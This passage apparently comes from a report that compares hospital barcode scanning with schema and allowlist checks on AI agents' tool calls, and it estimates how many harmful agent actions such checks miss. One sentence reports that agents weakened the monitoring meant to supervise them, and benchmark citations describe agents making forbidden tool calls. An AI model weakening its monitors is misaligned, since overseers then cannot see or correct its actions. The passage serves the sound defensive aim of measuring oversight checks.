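3. The remaining 63 cases produce an alert, and the nurse heeds about 52 of them.

The check stops about half the errors, although each of the three losses is at most 30 percent. The alert log contains only the 63 alerts, so a success rate calculated from it would be 82 percent.

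The calculation assumes that errors are equally common in scanned and unscanned doses. If they were three times as common in unscanned doses, scanning 70 percent of doses would cover only 44 percent of errors, and the check would stop about 32 errors in 100. The link found in the Netherlands between workarounds and errors makes some imbalance of this kind plausible, whatever the reason for that link.

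A study that counts errors on a whole ward includes all three losses, so it understates what scanning could achieve if nurses always used it as designed. A comparison limited to scanned doses excludes the loss from missing coverage but still includes the losses from copies and overrides. Without further observation, neither kind of study can show whether the barcode could have detected a remaining error if the nurse had used it properly.

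### What carries over to agents

These studies contain no data on agents, so any parallel has to be based on how the two kinds of system work. Each of the three losses has a counterpart in the online shop.

Coverage fails when a tool has no check in front of it. Suppose the shop adds a tool that issues store credit and connects it straight to the accounts system. The €200 limit and the list of national shops still apply to refunds, but not to credit. Unlike a ward, the shop can make coverage complete by sending every payment through one checking service. It can also measure coverage easily. If the accounts show 1,000 payments in a week and the checking service approved 940, 60 went out unchecked. A hospital has no such independent record of the tablets patients swallow.

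An identifier from an unreliable source can get past a check in the same way as a copied wristband. Suppose the payment service checks that an order belongs to the customer named in the call. If the agent takes both the customer number and the order number from a previous conversation, they match, and the refund goes to the previous customer, not the one writing now. The application can prevent this by supplying the customer number from the current customer's login, just as it supplies the number of an order picked from a menu. A login ties the number to the customer more firmly than a hospital can tie a wristband barcode to a patient.

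An agent usually can't override a failed schema check, but many systems send doubtful or high-value actions to a person for approval. Suppose a shop employee reviews 400 refunds a day, of which 2 are wrong. An employee who approves everything is right 99.5 percent of the time, so a high rate of correct decisions is almost no evidence that the review works. The useful measure is the share of wrong refunds the employee refuses, which the shop can learn only by checking a sample of approved refunds afterwards. The London results suggest that a specific warning, such as "the order in the tool call differs from the one in the customer's message", would get more attention than a general request to confirm.

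The hospital evidence on fatigue applies fairly directly to the person who approves refunds, but not to the validator or the agent, which do not get tired. Agents can depart from a procedure for other reasons, such as a performance target that conflicts with a rule, and OpenAI's disclosures include agents that weakened the monitoring meant to supervise them. Nurses' workload is a poor guide to how often agents depart from procedure.

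The Dutch figure of 62.7 percent can't be used to estimate how often agents' actions go unchecked, because the workarounds it counts were caused by tired people, missing wristbands and awkward carts. The share of an agent's actions that are checked depends mainly on which tools the developer has connected to the check, so it could be close to 100 percent at one company and close to zero at another.

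## Estimating the share of harmful agent actions that are well-formed

Together, hospital scanning results and agent tests suggest that roughly 60 to 99 percent of the harmful actions agents attempt would pass a schema and a tool allowlist, with the upper part of that range more likely for recent models. This estimate depends on several assumptions, and an operator can get a better one by counting such actions in its own system.

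### Attempted and executed actions

The share of harmful actions that are well-formed depends on whether the count includes actions that a check stopped. The attempted share is the well-formed fraction of all harmful actions an agent tries to take, and the executed share is the well-formed fraction of those that run. A malformed action that runs without being checked still counts as malformed.

If every call goes through a check that blocks all malformed calls and no others, then 100 percent of the harmful actions that run are well-formed, whether the check stops 90 of every 100 harmful attempts or only one. The well-formed share of attempted harmful actions is more informative, because it is 10 percent in the first case and 99 percent in the second.

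### A simple model

The model has three quantities:

- *f* is the share of harmful attempts with a defect that the check can detect.
- *r* is coverage, the share of actions that go through the check.
- *c* is the share of detectable defects that are actually stopped, among actions that go through the check.

Follow all harmful attempts through the system:

1. A share *f* has a detectable defect, and the remaining 1 − *f* is well-formed.
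2. Of the attempts with a defect, a share *r* reaches the check.
3. The check stops a share *c* of those, which is *f·r·c* of all harmful attempts.
4. Everything else runs, including all the well-formed attempts.

This gives

attempted share = 1 − *f*

executed share = (1 − *f*) / (1 − *f·r·c*)

For the online shop's 100 harmful refunds described earlier, *f* is 0.4 and *r·c* is 0.95. The formulas give a well-formed share of 60 percent among attempted harmful refunds and 97 percent among executed ones.

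The calculation depends on four assumptions. First, harmful attempts with a detectable defect go through the check as often as other actions do. Otherwise, an overall coverage figure will be wrong for them. Second, a stopped attempt does not return in another form. Third, the check does not also prevent well-formed harm, as it would if an alert made a nurse look again and notice a different error. Fourth, if *f* is inferred from a before-and-after study, the number and mix of harmful attempts stayed the same.

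### What the barcode results imply

A before-and-after study measures the share of harm prevented, which in the model is *f·r·c*. Dividing that by *r·c* gives *f*. In *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, Poon and colleagues found 50.8 percent fewer potential adverse drug events with scanning. Suppose that *r·c* was 0.9 on those units, for example because nurses scanned 95 percent of doses and the scans stopped 95 percent of the detectable errors:

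1. *f* = 0.508 / 0.9 = 0.56
2. attempted share = 1 − 0.56 = 44 percent
3. executed share = 0.44 / (1 − 0.508) = 89 percent

Excluding documentation errors, which fell largely because records became electronic, the reduction was about 31 percent. The table repeats the calculation for both reductions and three values of *r·c*.

| *r·c* | Harm prevented | *f* | Attempted share | Executed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
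| 0.7 | 51% | 0.73 | 27% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 51% | 0.56 | 44% | 89% |
| 1.0 | 51% | 0.51 | 49% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 31% | 0.44 | 56% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 0.34 | 66% | 95% |
| 1.0 | 31% | 0.31 | 69% | 100% |

A lower *r·c* leads to a higher *f*, because a less effective check can prevent half the harm only if most harmful errors are detectable. For the smaller reduction, chance affects the estimate much more than the choice of *r·c* does. The 31 percent figure is compatible with a true value from 10 to 47 percent, which at an *r·c* of 0.9 puts the attempted share between 48 and 89 percent.

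A hospital pharmacy study makes it possible to estimate *r·c* instead of assuming it. The researchers separated the errors that bar code scanning was meant to catch (target errors) from others, such as a wrong quantity. According to HealthDay's *Pharmacy bar code system cuts dispensing errors*, potential adverse drug events from target errors fell by 74 percent, and all potential adverse drug events fell by 63 percent. If harm from the other errors did not change, *r·c* was 0.74 and *f* was 0.63 / 0.74 = 0.85. The attempted share would then be 15 percent and the executed share 40 percent.

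This is far lower than at the bedside, but the tasks differ. Pharmacy staff pick packages from stock, and the barcode shows whether they picked the right one. The wrong quantities that the scan could not detect were mostly harmless. At the bedside, a nurse can also give half the dose or skip a pulse check. So *f* depends on the task as well as on the check.

### From a barcode scan to a schema

A barcode scan compares a drug with the patient's prescription. A schema can't make that comparison, so a hospital that replaced its scanners with a schema would detect fewer of the same errors. A schema would reject an invalid drug code, for example, but a scan would catch it too because the code would not match any prescription. The attempted share should therefore be at least as high for a schema as for a scan, so the bedside figures of 44 and 66 percent are lower bounds.

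One exception is that the Rotterdam scanners did not check the number of tablets, so a range rule could catch an error that the scan would miss, such as a nurse giving ten tablets instead of one. Such errors would have to be common to reverse the comparison.

The lower bound is less certain for agents. A nurse picks up a package that already has a valid code and cannot give a drug that does not exist, but an agent can invent a tool or leave out a required value. If many harmful agent attempts are malformed in ways like these, the share of attempts that are well-formed could be below the hospital figure. Only tests of agents can show how common such malformed attempts are.

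The error types that Poon and colleagues recorded also show how little a check of form would detect on a hospital ward. Imagine each dose as a call such as

`give_medicine(patient_id, drug_code, amount, unit, route)`

with a usual range for each drug and an allowlist of the drugs the hospital stocks. The table marks the potentially harmful errors found without scanning.

| Type of error | Number | Detectable from the call alone? | Reason |
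|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 86 | Rarely | An unrecorded dose leaves no call, and a wrong entry can have the right format |
| Dose | 63 | Sometimes | Only if the amount is outside the drug's usual range |
| Directions or monitoring | 28 | No | The call does not show whether the nurse took the patient's pulse |
| Wrong medication | 9 | No | The wrong drug also has a valid code |
| Other types | 27 | Sometimes | A rule can reject an impossible route but not a dose nobody gave |

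Excluding documentation errors leaves 127 errors. If the rules caught a third of the dose errors and of the other types, they would detect 30 of the 127, and the attempted share would be 76 percent. If they caught a tenth, they would detect 9, and the share would be 93 percent. Both fractions are guesses, but even catching a third would give a higher share than the scan did.

### What agent tests imply

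Agent tests measure the share of errors that are malformed. If malformed errors are as likely to be harmful as other errors, we can use this share as an estimate of *f*.

Guo and colleagues' figures for escape-room puzzles are shares of all calls, so they first need converting to shares of surplus calls, meaning calls beyond the minimum a puzzle requires. At difficulty 20, that minimum averages 36.6 calls, and Claude Opus 4.6 made 101.2 on average, a surplus of 64.6. Of those surplus calls, 0.3 were malformed, or about 0.5 percent. These shares are rough because the surplus includes harmless repeats and the published counts leave out some kinds of malformed call.

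| What the share measures | Malformed share | Attempted share |
|---|---|---|
| Critical failures, Barke and colleagues | 0.6% | 99% |
| Surplus calls, Claude Opus 4.6, difficulty 20 | 0.5% | more than 99% |
| Surplus calls, GPT-5.4, difficulty 20 | 0.6% | 99% |
| Surplus calls, GPT-5, difficulty 10 | 22% | 78% |
| All errors, Deshpande and colleagues | at most 42% | at least 58% |

The share of critical failures is probably too low for this estimate because it leaves out malformed calls that the agent later corrected. The escape-room counts include those calls and still give less than 1 percent for the two newer models.

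The design of the tools also affects the share of harmful actions that are malformed. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the same tools in up to 32 equivalent ways and gave eleven models the same 2,748 tasks. Some versions merged several tools into one, and others split a single action across several calls. Success rates ranged from 0 to 97 percent depending only on the schema.

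Merging all the tools in a domain into one caused by far the most failures of form, mainly because older Qwen models kept calling the original tool names. Two Qwen3.5 models and Gemma-4-12B had almost no such failures with any version of the tools. An operator who reorganises the tools may therefore need to measure *f* again, especially with an older model.

The result also depends on which calls count as harmful attempts. Sankar and colleagues' software blocked 1,702 calls, a third of which were malformed. All but 17 of the malformed calls were outside the agent's interface, and almost none of these could have changed anything. Excluding the calls outside the interface, the malformed share is 17 in 1,151, or 1.5 percent.

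A well-formed call can also be impossible to run, since a valid file path may point to a file that does not exist. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore separates calls that fit the schema from calls that can run. Trying to delete a missing file harms nobody, so it should not count as a harmful well-formed action.

It helps to judge malformed calls by what they were evidently meant to do. Liu, Tan and colleagues did this in a second set of runs, where the software translated calls that broke the schema into the actions they stood for and executed them. Under this rule, a call to a nonexistent `refund_customer` tool would count as a harmful attempt if it were for a stranger's order, but not if it were for the right one.

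### Whether malformed errors are as harmful as others

Let *m* be the malformed share of all wrong attempts, and let *k* be the chance that a malformed wrong attempt is harmful divided by the same chance for a well-formed one. Then

*f* = *m·k* / (*m·k* + 1 − *m*)

If *k* is 1, harm is independent of form and *f* equals *m*. The table gives the attempted share for other values.

| Malformed share of wrong attempts | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 |
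|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |
| 22% | 88% | 78% | 64% |
| 42% | 73% | 58% | 41% |

When malformed errors are rare, *k* hardly matters. At 42 percent, it can change the answer from nearly three-quarters to well under half.

Several findings suggest that *k* is below 1 for missing fields and wrong types. When Liu and colleagues executed malformed calls as the actions they represented, success rates rose for many combinations of older models and rewritten tools, so many of the rejected calls had expressed the right action. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) names incorrect arguments, such as the wrong recipient for an email or the wrong account for a transfer, as the most common way an agent with a reasonable plan causes harm through a tool. The wrong recipient's address normally has a valid format. In Shao and colleagues' study of screen-operating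 agents, the only type of defect whose effects included security exposure was failure to escalate, not schema mismatch.

For range checks and allowlists of targets, however, *k* could easily be above 1. A refund of €4,990 for a kettle does more damage than most wrong refunds, and an agent that tries to delete something outside its test environment may destroy a live database.

The hospital results also give a *k* above 1. Scanning reduced all non-timing errors by 41 percent but potentially harmful ones by 51 percent. With an *r·c* of 0.9, detectable errors were about 1.5 times as likely to be harmful as undetectable ones. Since a scan detects unordered drugs rather than badly formatted requests, this is weak evidence about missing fields in a tool call. Fewer errors also don't guarantee less harm. One group in the pharmacy study scanned only one dose when staff dispensed several doses of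 the same drug. Its target errors fell by 60 percent, but potential adverse drug events from those errors rose 2.4-fold.

### Base rates, bundled changes and retries

Different error rates don't by themselves prevent using data on nurses to estimate *f* for agents, because *f* is the share of harmful attempts that are well-formed. On the units without scanning, 11.5 percent of doses had a non-timing error, while an agent might make a wrong call once in a thousand. If every kind of error became ten times rarer, *f* would stay the same. It changes only if the mix of errors changes. The mix did change in the escape-room tests, where malformed calls fell faster than unsolved puzzles between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, and that change raises *f*.

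A more serious problem is that hospitals introduced scanners together with other improvements, which may also have reduced harm. On the Rotterdam wards that Jessurun and colleagues observed, the rate of potentially harmful errors fell by 90 percent, but nurses scanned the drug for only 56 percent of doses. Even if every harmful error were detectable and every scan worked, scanning should have prevented only about 56 percent of these errors. The formula gives an *f* of 1.6, but a share cannot exceed 1. Either the new packaging and other changes prevented much of the harm, or nurses scanned the riskier doses more often.

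Bundled improvements make *f* look too high and the attempted share look too low. For Poon's hospital, they are another reason to treat 44 percent as a minimum. Other changes, such as less experienced staff, can hide part of the benefit and make *f* look too low.

Retries are another difference from hospitals, because an agent often responds to a rejected call by sending a revised one. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of agents in business software, describes agents that failed to update a database record and created a new one instead. The new call is valid, but the database may contain two versions of the same record.

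Retries can halve the number of harmful actions a check prevents while barely changing the share of executed harmful actions that are well-formed. For example, if 20 of 100 harmful attempts are malformed and the check stops 18 of them, 82 are executed, of which 80 are well-formed. If half of the 18 return as well-formed harmful calls, the check prevents only 9 harmful actions, and 89 of the 91 executed are well-formed. The share is about 98 percent in both cases. An operator should count the first attempt at each action, because counting only the last would hide most malformed attempts.

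Some harm comes from actions that the agent never takes. *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents follow written procedures, found 6,349 failures (58 percent) in which the agent never made a required call with the right arguments, and 2,184 (20 percent) in which it made a forbidden call. Some of the 6,349 may be calls with wrong arguments, but a check cannot inspect a call that was never made. The forbidden calls mostly involved a few tools that change data, which agents used without first looking up what the manual required.

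The attempted share covers only actions. If *f* were 20 percent and harmful omissions were as common as harmful actions, the check could detect only 10 percent of harmful actions and omissions combined.

### The combined estimate

The table puts the estimates side by side.

| Basis | Attempted share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside scanning, all potential harm | 44% | Includes the benefit of electronic records |
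| Bedside scanning without documentation errors | 66% | Chance alone allows 48 to 89% |
| Bedside errors judged from the call alone | 76 to 93% | Guesses how many doses were out of range |
| All labelled agent errors | at least 58% | Includes harmless errors and older models |
| Surplus calls by two newer models | about 99% | Escape-room puzzles, with some malformed calls uncounted |

A reasonable range is 60 to 99 percent. The lower end is close to the minimum from labelled agent errors and somewhat below the scanning result without documentation errors. It rests on these assumptions:

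- The check consists of a schema and an allowlist of tools, and does not compare the call with a record of what this customer wants.
- Malformed errors are no more likely to be harmful than well-formed ones.
- The count includes first attempts and excludes omissions.
- The agent's tools have separate fields for a schema to test. With a command shell, nearly every harmful action is well-formed.

For recent models, probably more than 90 percent of harmful actions are well-formed. If 2 percent of these models' wrong attempts were malformed, the well-formed share of attempted harmful actions would fall to 90 percent only if malformed attempts were more than five times as likely as the others to cause harm. So large a difference is unlikely when the error is a missing field, but possible for a tool whose wrong values are often enormous.

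When *r·c* is 0.9, attempted shares of 60 to 99 percent give executed shares of 94 to nearly 100 percent. Because the executed shares are so close together, we cannot determine the attempted share from incident reports.

The range does not apply to a check that compares each call with an independent record of the intended action. If the shop's software accepts only the order the customer picked from a menu, the check resembles the pharmacy scan, where *f* was about 0.85. For errors in the order number, the attempted share could then be far below 60 percent, but the check would still miss a wrong amount or a refund the customer did not want.

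### Measuring the share in one's own system

An operator that can record calls before they reach the check does not need the hospital figures. It can measure *f* as follows:

1. Define harm for each tool and fix the version of the checks under test.
2. Record every proposed call before the check, including refused calls and calls that bypass the check, along with the conversation that led to it.
3. Draw a random sample of tasks and take the first attempt at each action.
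4. Translate each malformed call into the action it evidently stood for.
5. Have two people decide independently whether each attempt would have caused harm, without telling them whether the check refused it. A third person settles disagreements.
6. Replay the check on the original text of every harmful attempt, without executing anything.
7. Report the share that passes, with an interval and the number of attempts.

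Harmful attempts are rare, so the third step takes a lot of reading. If one call in 200 is harmful, reviewers have to read about 40,000 calls to find 200 harmful ones. An operator can save time by reading all the refused calls but only one in ten of the accepted ones. Each harmful accepted call must then count as ten, or the estimate of the malformed share will be far too high.

*Diagnosing with Insights* offers a usable definition of a malformed call for the replay. A call breaks its specification if it lacks a required parameter, has a value of the wrong type, names an unknown action or unlisted tool, or combines incompatible parameters. The paper also includes errors reported by the tool itself, but an operator should leave those out of the replay because a tool may reject a well-formed call after checking its records. The operator should then add its own ranges and allowlists to the definition.

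Deciding whether an attempt was harmful is harder than checking its form. Three of the researchers who worked with Shao developed categories of failure together, then sorted failures into them independently and reached a kappa of 0.95. In Rotterdam, two reviewers of 200 observation forms reached only 0.72 on whether a dose contained an error. Language models can help find attempts that may be harmful, but people need to check their labels, because even a label that most models agree on can be wrong. In the tests of rewritten tools, three models reviewed a sample of failed runs and reached a majority on the type of failure in 88 percent of cases.

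Suppose the shop's reviewers read a random sample of calls, and at least one of them marks 200 attempts as harmful. They agree on 160, and a third person upholds 20 of the other 40. The replay gives these results:

| Group | Attempts | Refused by the check | Passed | Attempted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers agree | 160 | 20 | 140 | 88% |
| Disputed but upheld | 20 | 7 | 13 | 65% |
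| Harmful in the final count | 180 | 27 | 153 | 85% |
| All 200 marked attempts | 200 | 36 | 164 | 82% |

The shop estimates that 85 percent of harmful attempts are well-formed, with a 95 percent interval of about 79 to 89 percent. Counting only the cases agreed to be harmful gives 88 percent, and counting all those marked harmful gives 82 percent, so disagreements about harm matter less here than sample size. The shop would need around 540 harmful attempts to narrow the interval to about 3 points on either side, and more if many came from the same customers or from one recurring fault, because such attempts are not independent.

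The same records also give the share of executed harmful actions that were well-formed. Suppose the check stopped 24 of the 27 malformed attempts, and the other 3 never reached it because they ran through an old part of the software. Then 156 harmful actions ran, and 153 of them (98 percent) were well-formed. Applying the check to the old software as well would have stopped the 3 malformed ones. To stop any of the other 153, the shop would need a check that uses information from outside the call.
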